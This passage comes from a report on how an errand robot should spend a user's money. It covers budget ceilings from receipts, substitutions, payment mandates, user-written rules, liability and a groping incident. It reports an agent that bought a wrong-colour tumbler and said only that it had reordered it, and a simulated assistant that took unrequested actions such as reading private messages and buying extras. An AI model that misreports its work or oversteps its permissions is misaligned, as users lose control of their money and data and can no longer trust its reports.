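| Cap | "No more than $110" | Anything up to $110 | 85% |
| Rough target | "About $90" | Roughly $75 to $102 | 49% |
| Range | "Between $70 and $110" | $70 to $110 | 87% |

The figures for "about $90" come from a questionnaire in which Li and colleagues asked 35 people for the lowest and highest payments they would still call "about" a given amount. The median answers were 17% below and 13% above that amount. For the test, they allowed 15% or 5 yuan either way, whichever was larger, and rounded the ends of the range outwards. A target of around 300 yuan, for example, allowed anything from 250 to 350.

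When agents missed a rough target, they usually spent too little. In 36% of tasks with a rough target, the basket cost less than the lower limit, which suggests that agents treat "about" as "at most". Li and colleagues count this as a failure because a much cheaper basket often means lower quality or fewer items. That makes sense for the dinner, since someone who said "about $90" probably didn't have a $40 meal for six in mind. But the lower end of a rough target is mainly a guide to quality, so if the fishmonger has cut the price of the usual pie to $70, the robot shouldn't add $5 of olives to reach the target.

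The household usually spends $70 to $110, but the user never stated that range. The robot can treat $110 as a cap and $70 as a hint about quality. It shouldn't add the 13% tolerance for "about", which would let it spend $124, because the user never said "about".

### The dinner errand and the four factors

The robot is looking at the $90 fish pie, and the user is in a meeting.

The robot needs to know that the pie feeds six, contains no nuts and will be ready in time. It can learn all of this at the counter.

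**Reversibility.** People in the study agreed about final sales more than about any other factor, and nearly all of them wanted to confirm first. Households buy fresh fish and other food they can't return several times a week, so a robot that applied this literally would constantly call the user about groceries. Disappointing food is also gone much sooner than an unwanted coat, so the rule for clothes looks too strict for ordinary groceries. It still makes sense for unusual ones, such as the $140 seafood dinner from the earlier calculation, because the robot can't buy it now and let the user decide later.

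**Relative price.** At $90, the pie is in the middle of what the household usually pays.

The guests are coming tonight, so the robot has good reason to buy a familiar dish without waiting for an answer, but not to pay more for it. In the study, low stock made people more careful when the evidence was weak, while it made the models more willing to buy. A claim that an item is the last one shouldn't change the robot's spending limit, even when it's true.

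On these facts, the robot can reasonably buy the pie without asking. Most people in the study withheld permission even in its favourable case, which is a reason for caution. The main difference here is that this household has bought the same pie before, from the same shop and for the same purpose. A repeated purchase is much better evidence of what the user would allow than a good match with their tastes.

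### Working out a ceiling from receipts

Suppose the robot finds eight dinners from the past year, each for five to seven people including guests. The totals (invented, like the other sums here) are $70, $78, $84, $90, $92, $96, $100 and $110. It also finds a birthday dinner that cost $165.

The robot should leave the birthday out of its calculation because nothing suggests that tonight is special. It could then set its limit with a standard statistical rule, such as the average plus two standard deviations. That comes to about $115, which is already more than the household has paid for any ordinary dinner with guests. Including the birthday would raise the limit to $154, and the robot could then buy the $140 seafood dinner tonight because of one party a year ago.

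The highest ordinary total, $110, is a safer ceiling. It is easy to explain to the user, and they have paid that much before. But it relies on a single receipt, so the robot should check that nothing unusual raised the total, such as an extra bottle of wine that a guest paid for later.

The ceiling has to cover everything the user pays. Fees made up 58% of the egg bill, and a limit on the price of the eggs alone would have missed them. For the fish pie, the sum might be:

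- pie: $90
- deposit on the baking dish: $12
- carrier bag: $0.50
- total: $102.50

The total is below $110. A $100 pie would also look affordable on the chalkboard, but it would cost $112.50 with the extras. The easiest method is for the robot to subtract the $12.50 in extras from $110 first, which leaves $97.50 for the pie. If the robot buys dessert at another shop, that comes out of the same $110.

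The robot should count the full $12 deposit on the dish against the ceiling. This is slightly too strict, since the money should come back, but the household recovers it only if someone returns the dish, and the robot can't promise that on the user's behalf. It should mention the dish when it gets home. Past totals should also include deposits, or the comparison will be wrong.

Tipping depends on local custom. Few people tip a fishmonger, but not tipping a delivery driver can be unfair to the driver and embarrassing for the user. The robot should tip only when the household normally does, and should then choose food cheap enough to leave money for the tip.

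A serious objection to using receipts at all is that the user saw those dinners before paying for them. The receipts show what the user was willing to spend personally, and people may allow a robot less. The robot should ideally ask before leaving: "Up to $110 all in?" A one-word reply turns its estimate into a stated cap, which agents follow far more reliably than a rough target. If the user doesn't reply, the robot could keep the $110 ceiling for dishes the household has bought before and use a lower one, such as the $91 median, for anything new. In a new household with no receipts, it has to ask.

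The ceiling also needs to change over time. If the price of fish rises and the ceiling doesn't, the robot will eventually be unable to buy dinner, so it should ask the user for a new ceiling when the usual dish costs more than the current ceiling allows. It shouldn't raise the ceiling by itself. If it used the statistical rule and bought a $115 dinner, that purchase would become part of the history and raise the next ceiling, even though the user had never chosen to spend more. The robot should therefore leave its unchecked purchases out of the calculation.

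Purchases that the user approved when asked are only slightly better evidence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant. In one group, 31 of 35 people set a rule that the assistant must ask before spending money. It then asked those 31 to approve $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass, neither of which was part of the task. In each case, 19 agreed. Some may have wanted the extras, and others may have approved them without much thought. If the user approves the $140 dinner while in a meeting, the robot can buy it tonight, but next month's ceiling should still be $110.

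## What should the robot do when the item is unavailable?

At three o'clock the robot reaches the counter and finds that the $90 fish pie has sold out. It could buy the pie in another size or from another maker, buy a different dish, try another shop, ask the user, or go home without dinner. The evidence on how to choose comes from software agents with simulated users and from grocery delivery, where human shoppers make the same choice every day.

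The user asked only for "something nice" and the robot chose the pie, so another dish could still satisfy the request. If the user had said "get the fish pie", the robot would need a better reason to think the user would accept a different dish.

### What the item was for

Which?'s *Unknown item in bagging area*, a survey of British supermarket shoppers, reports that a Tesco customer who ordered Jif lemon juice for pancakes received Cif lemon toilet cleaner, which has a similar name but a different use. Instacart describes the same problem in its own software. Lemon soap was a strong match by name, but customers much preferred juice, so the company gave more weight to customers' past choices.

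Whether a less absurd swap is right depends on the occasion. *Substitutions and short shelf lives*, from the British complaints service Resolver, calls it ridiculous that one shopper received a curry instead of a fish pie. The swap seems reasonable for a quick supper, since both are hot meals that need no cooking, but it would be a poor one for guests who don't eat spicy food.

Ingredients are harder to replace than finished dishes. *Repurposing of Resources* (2021) points out that a substitute has to work in the dish as well as suit the person eating it, and that it may require the cook to make the dish differently. According to the paper, a film service can show a list of suggestions and needs only one of them to be good, while a grocer gets a single chance to propose a replacement. The robot also gets only one chance whenever the user can't look at a phone.

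### An order of checks

Unlike a hard constraint such as the nut allergy, a soft preference is one the user would give up for something else, as when someone who likes the fishmonger's pie would happily eat another maker's. The robot can run through the options in this order:

1. **Safety and allergy.** Does it contain nuts, or can nobody say?
2. **Purpose.** Will it feed six people tonight without anyone having to cook?
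3. **Price.** Is the full cost within the limit?
4. **Taste.** Has the household bought it before, or something close to it?
5. **Reversibility.** If the guess is wrong, can the user return it or use it another day?

Suppose the robot finds five options. Its limit, worked out earlier from the receipts, is $110 for dishes the household has bought before and $91 for new ones.

| Option | Price with extras | Result |
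|---|---|---|
| Prawn and cashew curry for six | $80.00 | Fails on allergy |
| Side of salmon | $75.00 | Fails on purpose, because nobody has agreed to cook |
| Seafood dinner for six | $140.00 | Fails on price |
| Chicken pie for six from the butcher next door | $84.00 | Passes the first three checks, but is new to the household |
| Two small fish pies, each for three | $96.50 | Passes the first four checks |

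The robot should buy the two small pies without asking. The shop won't take them back, but they are the usual dish and any leftovers will freeze.

If the small pies were also sold out, the chicken pie would be next, but the robot should check its records again before buying it. If every dinner for guests in the past year was fish, somebody may not eat meat. A habit can come from a strict requirement that nobody wrote down, and the robot may notice this only when it is about to break the habit. If the records show that the same guests have eaten chicken, it can buy the pie. Otherwise it should ask, or look for fish elsewhere.

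A robot that applies its criteria in a strict order can reject a good option for a trivial reason, such as a perfect dish that costs $111 when the limit is $110. That strictness is acceptable for allergies, on which the robot shouldn't compromise. For price, the robot can ask for the extra dollar if the user is free to answer. It should weigh taste and reversibility together, since an unfamiliar dish is less risky if it will keep until the weekend.

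### Searching, swapping and skipping

In 13 of the 130 tasks in iPrefBench, the test on a simulated iPhone, the user's preferred item is unavailable. The agent should notice, tell the user, and then either accept a suitable alternative or stop. Ning and colleagues found that agents asked 2.3 times as many questions on these tasks as usual, and every agent did better on the details that only the user knew. Agents seem more likely to ask questions when an item is unavailable than when the request leaves out a detail.

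However, the seven agents normally averaged only about one question for every five tasks, so 2.3 times as many is roughly one for every two. They still asked nothing in many tasks where an item was missing.

Ning and colleagues describe three failures in detail. In the first, a simulated user named Jordan wanted the ribeye steak from a previous Costco order. The agent ran ten different searches, went through the meat and seafood section twice, and reached the 50-step limit with an empty basket. Jordan would have accepted a strip steak from another familiar shop, but the agent never asked.

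In the second, Jordan wanted to replace an insulated tumbler. The agent found the right model and noticed that the cream version might be out of stock. Jordan would have accepted black, but the agent bought a pink one ("Rose Quartz") and reported that it had reordered the tumbler, without mentioning the colour.

The third agent was assembling a weekly Trader Joe's grocery order and couldn't find the orange chicken that Jordan bought every time. It considered searching for other chicken, but moved on to gnocchi and placed the order without a replacement, even though grilled chicken strips would have been fine.

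The tumbler is the most troubling of the three cases, although it was the closest to what Jordan wanted. An empty basket is obvious, but Jordan would probably discover the pink tumbler only on opening the parcel, when it was too late to cancel the order. With the fish pie, the user might find out in front of the guests.

Endless searching would also be worse in a shop than on a phone, because a robot that kept asking a shopkeeper for the same pie would hold up the queue. The robot should set a limit before it starts looking, such as one more shop or twenty minutes. If the first shop has only small pies, the robot can ask the staff to hold them, then phone a second shop before walking there.

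### Preferences that bend and preferences that appear late

*ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on 100 shopping and 100 travel tasks in which simulated users hold four kinds of preference:

- **Hard:** the user has a fixed requirement but doesn't mention it at first. Missing it scores 0.
- **Soft:** the user would like something but can live without it. Missing it earns part of a point.
- **Unachievable:** nothing available satisfies the user's first choice, but there is a fallback. One traveller wants an upgrade for under $150 and will settle for $200. Meeting the fallback earns the full point.
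- **Triggered:** the preference is conditional on something the user learns along the way. A runner may want carbon-fibre plates only after hearing that some shoes have them.

The simulated user reveals a fallback only after the agent explains that the first choice is unavailable. This is a sensible way to model users, since few would volunteer "and if there's no pie, get chicken", but most could answer at once if told the pie was gone.

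The scores below are the lowest and highest averages among five models, with a standard prompt:

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Soft | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Unachievable | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

The scores for soft preferences overstate performance, since an agent that ignores a soft preference still gets partial credit. The shopping scores for unachievable preferences are also a poor measure of negotiation. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 0.67 even though it sent the user no messages in at least half of its completed shopping runs, so it must often have met the fallback by luck. The travel tasks make this less likely by including a decoy that meets every preference except the fallback, and scores there were lower. The scores for triggered preferences somewhat understate performance,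 because the simulated user failed to reveal those preferences in about a quarter of the cases where it should have.

The models tested are at least a generation old, and the strongest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. Telling the models to declare any uncertainty before each step didn't reliably help. With that instruction, the weakest model asked so many questions that it finished only 22.5% of its travel tasks, down from 95.7%.

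*ACCORD* also gives "hard" preferences too little weight to protect someone with a food allergy or intolerance. An agent's main score is the average across all of a user's preferences. In one sample task, a lactose-intolerant shopper has six preferences for a protein powder. A powder that contains milk but meets the other five would score 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83. A dairy-free powder that misses only a soft preference, worth 0.4 when missed, would score 5.4 ÷ 6 = 0.90. The scores are nearly the same, though the first powder could make the shopper ill. A stricter measure counts only perfect outcomes, so it fails both powders and doesn't distinguish between them. An errand robot needs to check allergies and intolerances separately, before it averages any scores.

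### What grocery customers accept

Substitutions are common. In the Which? survey of late 2025, 20% of online shoppers had received one in their latest order, down from 29% the year before.

The most detailed evidence on which ones people accept comes from a simulation. Hoang and Breugelmans (2022), in *Sorry, the product you ordered is out of stock*, had 3,405 UK shoppers choose a product, then told them that it had run out and offered a replacement. Some replacements had the same flavour but came from another brand, and others had the same brand but a different flavour. These are the shares that shoppers accepted:

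| Product | Same flavour | Same brand | Bought in the past year | Not bought in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal | 41% | 21% | 62% | 29% |
| Crisps | 65% | 35% | 81% | 49% |
| Frozen pizza | 79% | 63% | 88% | 64% |
| Margarine | 56% | 65% | 84% | 50% |
| Ketchup | 55% | 71% | 84% | 56% |

Hoang and Breugelmans attribute the split to what distinguishes products of the same type. People choose cereal, crisps and pizza mostly by flavour, while a brand of margarine or ketchup mainly indicates quality. Fish pie is probably more like pizza, so another shop's fish pie should be a safer substitute than the fishmonger's crab tart.

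In all five categories, people were more likely to accept a replacement they had bought before. The researchers didn't assign past purchases at random, and people who buy many varieties are more willing to accept substitutes anyway, but the effect remained after the researchers allowed for this tendency. This supports choosing the small fish pies over the chicken.

Price differences had no significant overall effect, but nobody in the simulation paid for anything. Real customers have complained about replacements that cost more than the original, according to *How Instacart Uses Machine Learning to Suggest Replacements for Out-of-Stock Products* (2026), an Instacart article reposted by Machine Learning Times. Instacart's ranking system had favoured well-known brands, which many shops stock, over cheaper own-label products. The company responded by ranking replacements separately for each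 retailer.

Walmart's figures are much higher than those in the simulation. *How Walmart is Using A.I. To Make Smarter Substitutions in Online Grocery* (Venkatesan, 2021) reports that customers accepted over 95% of substitutions after Walmart introduced software that weighs hundreds of variables, including brand, price and the customer's preferences. Venkatesan is a Walmart executive and doesn't give the earlier rate. A 2020 survey described in RetailWire's *Can AI solve e-grocery's erratic out-of-stock substitutions?* found shoppers much less satisfied. About half of online grocery buyers had found items out of stock, and only 17% of those buyers could buy acceptable substitutes for everything missing.

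Acceptance can also overstate how much customers like a substitute. Someone with guests arriving may accept a dish they don't much like because the alternative is no dinner. The robot should be more careful than a supermarket about substitutions, because a grocery customer can usually refuse a substitute at the door and get the money back, whereas the robot has already spent the user's money when it gets home.

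### Choosing a backup before leaving

Delivery services avoid some of this guesswork by asking in advance. Instacart's *Replacements* describes three choices for each item: a specific replacement, the best match the shopper can find, or a refund. Instacart saves the specific replacement for later orders. *Substitutions*, from the Australian service Milkrun, describes a sequence in which the picker tries the customer's preferred alternative, then the best match, and refunds the item if neither is available.

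Services differ in what they do when the customer expresses no preference. Shipt's shoppers contact the customer about each missing item, according to *What are substitution preferences?* Sprouts defaults to "best match", according to *Can I replace items after checkout?* The errand robot could contact the user if they are free to reply and otherwise choose the best match.

People don't much like making these choices, though. Instacart's customers leave the replacement to the shopper about half the time. The Baymard Institute, which tests how easy websites are to use, found that setting substitutes one by one felt to users like doing the shopping again, and that many wanted to allow all substitutions or none. But an all-or-nothing setting doesn't suit most households. In a pandemic-era survey reported by Supermarket News, about 90% of online grocery shoppers named at least one product for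 which they would accept no substitute.

For the dinner, the robot would only need to add one line to the message it sends before leaving: "If there's no fish pie, is chicken all right?" It needn't ask about the carrier bag. It should also look for answers the user has already given. Jordan's old grocery orders, for example, included the notes "no replacement" for ice cream cones and "refund only" for eggs.

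Going home with nothing is sometimes the right choice, for instance when no dish passes the allergy check or when the user needs one exact item, such as a spare part. The robot should then tell the user straight away, rather than when it gets home, so that there is still time to make other plans, such as ordering a takeaway.

### Telling the user

After a substitution, the user needs to know what changed, why, what it did to the price, and how to undo it. The robot could send this from the shop:

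> The large fish pie had sold out, so I bought two small ones. They cost $6 more. The shop won't take them back, but you can freeze them if you'd rather have something else.

The message doesn't ask for a reply, so the user can read it after the meeting. The robot should still send it immediately, because the user may know something that changes the plan, such as that one guest has cancelled.

The user is paying $6 more for the small pies than the large one would have cost. The small pies came to $96.50. The large pie would have come to $102.50, but that included a $12 deposit on the dish, which the household would have got back. Without the deposit, it would have cost $90.50 with its bag. It is easy to overlook the deposit and mistake the difference for a $6 saving.

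Shops differ on who pays when a substitute costs more. Asda told Which? that it never charges more for a substitute and refunds the difference if the replacement is cheaper. Staples charges or refunds the difference on its same-day delivery site. A robot has no profit margin to absorb the extra cost, so the user always pays it, and the robot should always tell them about it, even when the total is within the limit.

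## Can payment caps and standing rules replace judgement?

So far, only the robot's own reasoning has stopped it from spending $140 on dinner after it worked out a ceiling of $110. A payment system could instead refuse the payment, whatever the robot had concluded. The user could also write standing rules, such as "never buy from a new shop", that apply to every errand. Both help, but neither covers most of what can go wrong on the dinner errand. The evidence comes from payment protocols, an experiment with a simulated assistant, and US law, and none of it involves robots.

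### How a payment system enforces limits

The Stanford coffee robot had the simplest kind of cap, since it could spend only the money in its bag. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, does something similar for electronic payments. It uses mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what an agent may buy, from whom and for how much. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how a purchase works when the user is away:

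1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate that contains the limits. A trusted screen, separate from the agent, shows it to the user for approval.
2. The user leaves.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the contents and price.
4. The agent writes and signs a "closed" mandate for that exact basket.
5. The shop and the payment provider compare the closed mandate with the open one, and refuse the purchase if it breaks a limit.

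The robot could talk itself into the $140 seafood dinner, but that wouldn't change the payment provider's answer.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can place on a payment, including the amount, the seller, the date and the running total. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* adds a list of permitted items. Neither includes a limit by category, such as "food only". Card issuers can restrict some cards by type of shop, but a card restricted to supermarkets wouldn't stop a robot from buying a toaster at one.

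A mandate for the dinner might look like this:

| Limit | Setting | What it stops | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $110 per payment | The $140 seafood dinner | $110 of oysters |
| Seller | The fishmonger, the butcher and the bakery | Wine from the off-licence | Anything those three shops sell |
| Time | Noon to 5 p.m. today | A second dinner tomorrow | A pie bought at 4:55 that takes two hours to cook |
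| Running total | $110 over at most three payments | A $100 main course and then a $20 cake | A $60 main course and then a $50 cake |

AP2 counts the maximum payment in cents, so the robot has to enter a $110 cap as 11000. If it entered 110, it could spend only $1.10. An example in AP2's documentation gives the maximum as 100.50, although the field is supposed to hold a whole number of cents.

The user could rule out the oysters by listing permitted items, but AP2 then requires the basket to contain exactly the listed quantities and nothing else. If the mandate lists one large fish pie and the fishmonger rings up the $0.50 carrier bag as a separate item, the checkout fails. Adding the bag to the mandate would force the robot to buy one. The user would have to approve another mandate to allow two small pies instead of the large one, and AP2's *Flow Examples* leaves developers to decide how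 an agent chooses between mandates.

For an errand as vague as "something nice", it is better to leave the item list out of the mandate, because a list may block the right dinner. Without a list, the robot may buy the wrong dinner, so the user has to rely on its judgement within the cap.

That judgement has to include the nut allergy. If the fishmonger sells the $80 prawn and cashew curry, the payment would go through, because the curry is within budget and the shop is approved. A list of approved items would exclude the curry but still allow a fish pie whose recipe changed last week, because AP2 identifies items by product code. The ladder errand involves no payment, so the robot could give away the user's own ladder or crush the neighbour's flowerbed without breaking any limit in the mandate. And if two guests cancel at three o'clock, the mandate the user approved at noon still allows dinner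 for six.

AP2 is also new. Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because no complete public one existed. A small fishmonger may be among the last shops to adopt AP2.

### AESP's eight checks

Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes a similar system for cryptocurrency payments, the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol. The user writes one or more policies, and AESP runs eight checks on each payment in a fixed order:

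1. Is the amount within the limit for a single payment?
2. Is the time within the permitted hours?
3. Is the recipient on the approved list?
4. Is the blockchain on the approved list?
5. Is the type of transaction on the approved list?
6. If the user wants to review the first payment under this policy, has the agent already made one?
7. Will enough money remain in the account?
8. Will the payment stay within the daily, weekly and monthly budgets?

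Each check is a simple comparison that doesn't depend on a language model. The last one also sets the money aside, so two simultaneous requests can't both spend the remaining $110.

Like AP2, AESP has no category check. Its review of first payments is useful for errands because it involves the user when a policy is new and most likely to contain a mistake. But it covers only the first payment under each policy, rather than the first payment to each shop. After the robot has bought one fish pie, it could pay the butcher for the first time without review, as long as the butcher is on the approved list.

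A payment needs to pass only one of the user's policies. Suppose the user has a dinner policy with a $110 cap and a household repairs policy with a $300 cap and no list of approved shops. The $140 seafood dinner fails the dinner policy but passes the repairs policy, because AESP can't distinguish a dinner from a repair. The loosest policy therefore sets the user's real limit, even if they have forgotten about it.

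When a payment fails every policy, AESP sends the user an approval request, which expires after 30 minutes by default. If the robot asked at three o'clock while the user was in meetings until five, the request would expire at half past three, and the robot would still need a fallback.

Wang hasn't yet reported test results. Wang plans to run 1,000 unauthorised and 500 legitimate invented requests, aiming to block at least 90% of the unauthorised ones and no more than 5% of the legitimate ones. About 950 of the unauthorised requests are designed to fail at least one of the eight checks. Success would therefore mostly show that the software applies its rules correctly, not that the rules match what users want.

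AESP's guarantee also depends on the robot having no other way to pay. A robot carrying the user's ordinary bank card could bypass the checks.

### Knowing the total in advance

A cap applies to the final payment, but the robot needs to know the total before it pays, which can be difficult online. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) assessed 330 merchants with online stores and could determine the full total at only 18. The page for one resort, examined more closely, listed a nightly rate and said it included a mandatory charge, but didn't mention tax. A robot could read the whole page and still not know whether the stay fitted the budget.

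This was a pilot study. The software identified itself as automated, and some sites turn such visitors away, so a person might have found the total more often. Since May 2025, a US federal rule has required sellers of short-term lodging and live-event tickets to show a total price, though they can leave out government charges and shipping until later in the purchase.

At the fish counter, the robot can ask for the total price of the pie, dish and bag before it orders. Otherwise it may not find out that the total is too high until the payment fails, when the pie is already wrapped and people are waiting in line.

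### Asking about anything above the cheapest

A cap also leaves the robot free to spend up to the limit. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for requests that don't include a budget. The agent must ask before it buys anything that costs more than the cheapest product that meets the request.

In a test of 24 legitimate requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, the rule unnecessarily interrupted all 16 that named no budget. It interrupted none of the 8 that named one, because it treats a stated budget as permission to spend that much.

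The researchers chose the mix of requests, so the overall rate of 16 in 24 is not an estimate of what users would experience. But the pattern is a problem for errands like the dinner, where the user didn't mention money. If the supermarket sold a $35 lasagne that feeds six, the robot would have to ask about the $90 fish pie every time, even though the household has bought it for years.

The rule also requires judgement, because the robot must first decide which products meet the request. If it decides that the lasagne isn't "nice", the pie may become the cheapest match, and the robot wouldn't need to ask. How the robot reads one vague word could therefore determine whether the user hears about $55 of extra spending.

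Getting a budget before the errand solves most of this, although the robot could then spend $110 when $90 would have done.

### When people write their own rules

Standing rules seem to offer the same benefit on a larger scale, because the user decides once and the decision applies to every errand. Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant tested this. Its main analysis was preregistered, or made public before the data came in. In August 2026, 113 US adults who didn't work in software each supervised the assistant through the same day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant took 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

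Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Approving every action (34 people).** Nothing happened until the person allowed it.
- **Review by a model (44 people).** A language model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones.
- **Writing rules (35 people).** Before the day began, people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five of the 18 actions belonged to no category and ran automatically.

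The rule-writers had the weakest protection, blocking 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% among people who approved every action. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their blocking rate was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with model review, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups.

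People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. Still, 148 unrequested actions went through, mostly because the rule-writers approved them when the assistant asked. They approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically.

These are the shares of people who approved each unrequested action when the assistant asked about it:

| Unrequested action | Approving every action | Review by a model | Writing rules |
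|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Part of the difference comes from who saw the questions. Rule-writers who had chosen "never" for private information didn't get a question about their messages, so those who did were probably more relaxed about privacy. This can't explain the results for money, because only four rule-writers didn't get a question about the lounge pass. Even if all four would have refused, 54% of the group would have approved it, still well above 32%.

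Fatigue doesn't explain it well either. The rule-writers answered 10.9 questions on average, while the people asked to approve every action answered 18 and refused more of them.

A more plausible explanation is that "ask" feels like a safeguard but only postpones the decision until the assistant has a specific, reasonable-sounding proposal. Having written a rule, people may also have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed some kind of check. Yan didn't collect people's reasons, so the study can't confirm this. But in 56 cases, a rule-writer was asked about an action they had said before the task that the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

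The categories may also have been too broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted, so "ask" was the sensible choice for many people. This doesn't explain the answers about private information, where 23 of 35 people chose "ask" even though "never" would have blocked nothing useful. However, they couldn't have known in advance what the assistant would need.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, a call to confirm a flight was outside the task, but most people willingly allowed it. The money and messages weren't real, which probably made people more willing to let the assistant use them.

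Assignment to groups was also only partly random. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the rule-writing group alone to even up the numbers. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap between rule-writers and people who approved everything was 25.0 points, so the later recruits didn't create the result. But only 16 of those 94 were rule-writers, and the confidence interval runs from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

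Rules didn't save much time either. People who wrote rules spent about 13 seconds less, including the time spent writing them, than people who approved every action, and the difference was not statistically significant. Rules would probably save more time over months of errands. The rule-writers also felt no less in control than other participants, so a user's confidence in their rules is poor evidence that the rules work.

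### Writing rules that decide something

For the dinner, "ask before spending money" would be a poor rule. While the user is in a meeting, it produces either no answer or a hasty yes. Yan suggests narrower rules, for instance by recipient or amount. A household could write:

- **Allow:** dishes we have bought before, from our usual shops, up to $110 with all extras.
- **Never:** food that contains nuts, or that nobody can vouch for.
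- **Ask:** anything else. If I don't answer, choose something from the "allow" rule or buy nothing.

A payment system could enforce the limits on shops and the $110 cap. It couldn't enforce the rule about nuts, which is the most important one, so the robot has to apply that rule itself by asking the fishmonger.

Even a clear "never" rule fails if the software doesn't recognise that it applies. Yan had a language model sort 120 software tools into categories from their descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The system missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. A robot would have similar trouble classifying its actions. It might not count a $12 deposit on a baking dish as spending, or signing up for a loyalty card as giving out private information.

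For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan also proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This would suit asking the fishmonger to hold a pie, but not buying a dinner that the shop won't take back.

### Who pays for an unauthorised purchase?

Suppose the user sets a $110 limit and the robot buys the $140 seafood dinner anyway. The robot had no actual authority, but the fishmonger has sold the food and wants to keep the money. According to AP2's documentation, purchases by agents leave liability ambiguous. PayPal says accountability should rest with the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not the agent. That is a company's view, not law, and it doesn't settle which of the three should pay.

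US contract law mostly favours the shop. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under section 14, an "electronic agent", which includes a computer program acting without human review, can form a contract with another program or with a person, even if nobody looked at what the program agreed to. The official comments describe such a program as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. A user therefore can't get out of a purchase just because they never saw it.

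However, Section 14 doesn't make every automated purchase binding. The ordinary rules about mistakes and unfair terms still apply, and it isn't obvious how a law written for electronic transactions covers a robot talking to a fishmonger. UETA lets people undo some errors, but mainly those they make while dealing with somebody else's automated system, which is a different situation from an error by their own robot.

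Agency law supports the same conclusion. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a customer can be bound by a purchase their assistant had no permission to make, if the customer's own conduct gave the shop good reason to believe the assistant had permission. Courts might not apply this doctrine directly to a robot, but sending a robot to a shop with a working payment card looks much like telling the shop that the robot may buy things.

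Here a mandate could protect the user, because a fishmonger whose till has just read a $110 limit can't reasonably believe that the robot may spend $140. But it can also count against them. If the robot buys the cashew curry for $80, the shop has signed evidence that the user approved payments of up to $110, and the mandate contains no restriction on nuts. Users should therefore set mandates for what they expect to spend, rather than add a generous margin for convenience.

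Card protections are weaker than many people expect. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from the purchase. Someone who gave the robot the card and served the seafood to six guests would struggle to meet either condition.

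The rules for debit cards and bank transfers are stricter still. They generally don't cover payments by someone the customer gave the card to, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. According to the regulator's official commentary, the customer is fully liable even when that person spends more than the customer allowed. The rules refer to "a person", which a robot is not. But if a bank treats the robot as the customer's tool, the payment is the customer's own, so the customer probably pays under either reading.

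The user could still try to recover the money from someone else. A shop may agree to a refund, and a payment provider that ignored a mandate's limit might be responsible for the excess. A human assistant who overspent might have to repay the difference, but a robot has no money, so the user would have to claim against its maker. Whether that claim succeeded would depend on the terms of sale and on whether the robot was defective.

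Any of these disputes would depend on what the robot knew when it paid. As de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out, the agent's own record may be the only evidence of the terms it saw, so the robot should keep the receipt, a photo of the price board and the fishmonger's answer about nuts. The user can also limit the loss by giving the robot a prepaid card with $110 on it. The card works in any shop that takes cards, and the fishmonger doesn't have to adopt a new protocol.

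## How should the robot treat strangers, including those who want its money?

Payment limits protect the user. The people the robot meets on the way to the fishmonger never agreed to the errand, get nothing from it and can't set terms in advance. A sensible starting point is that the robot owes them what a considerate person on the same errand would, plus some extra care because it is heavy, carries cameras and never tires of waiting. They can expect:

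- a safe distance
- a fair place in the queue
- an honest answer about what it is and whom it serves
- as little recording as possible
- no pressure to help

The evidence comes from university studies of robots among the public, news reports from 2026, and tests of software agents that buy from dishonest sellers.

Sometimes strangers need protection from the robot's own user. On 10 October 2026, outside a fast-food restaurant in Cologne, a humanoid robot about four feet tall came up behind a 16-year-old girl and groped her, according to police. Daily Voice's *Robot Gropes Teen Girl Outside Restaurant In Livestreamed Incident* (2026) reports that the robot's 16-year-old owner and a 19-year-old friend were streaming the scene and commenting on it. CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* (2026) also reports that police seized the robot. The title of the police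 press release describes the robot as presumably remote-controlled. If it was, the case is not evidence about a robot's own judgement, but it is a good reason to build robots that keep their hands off strangers whoever is giving the orders.

### Keeping a distance and a place in the queue

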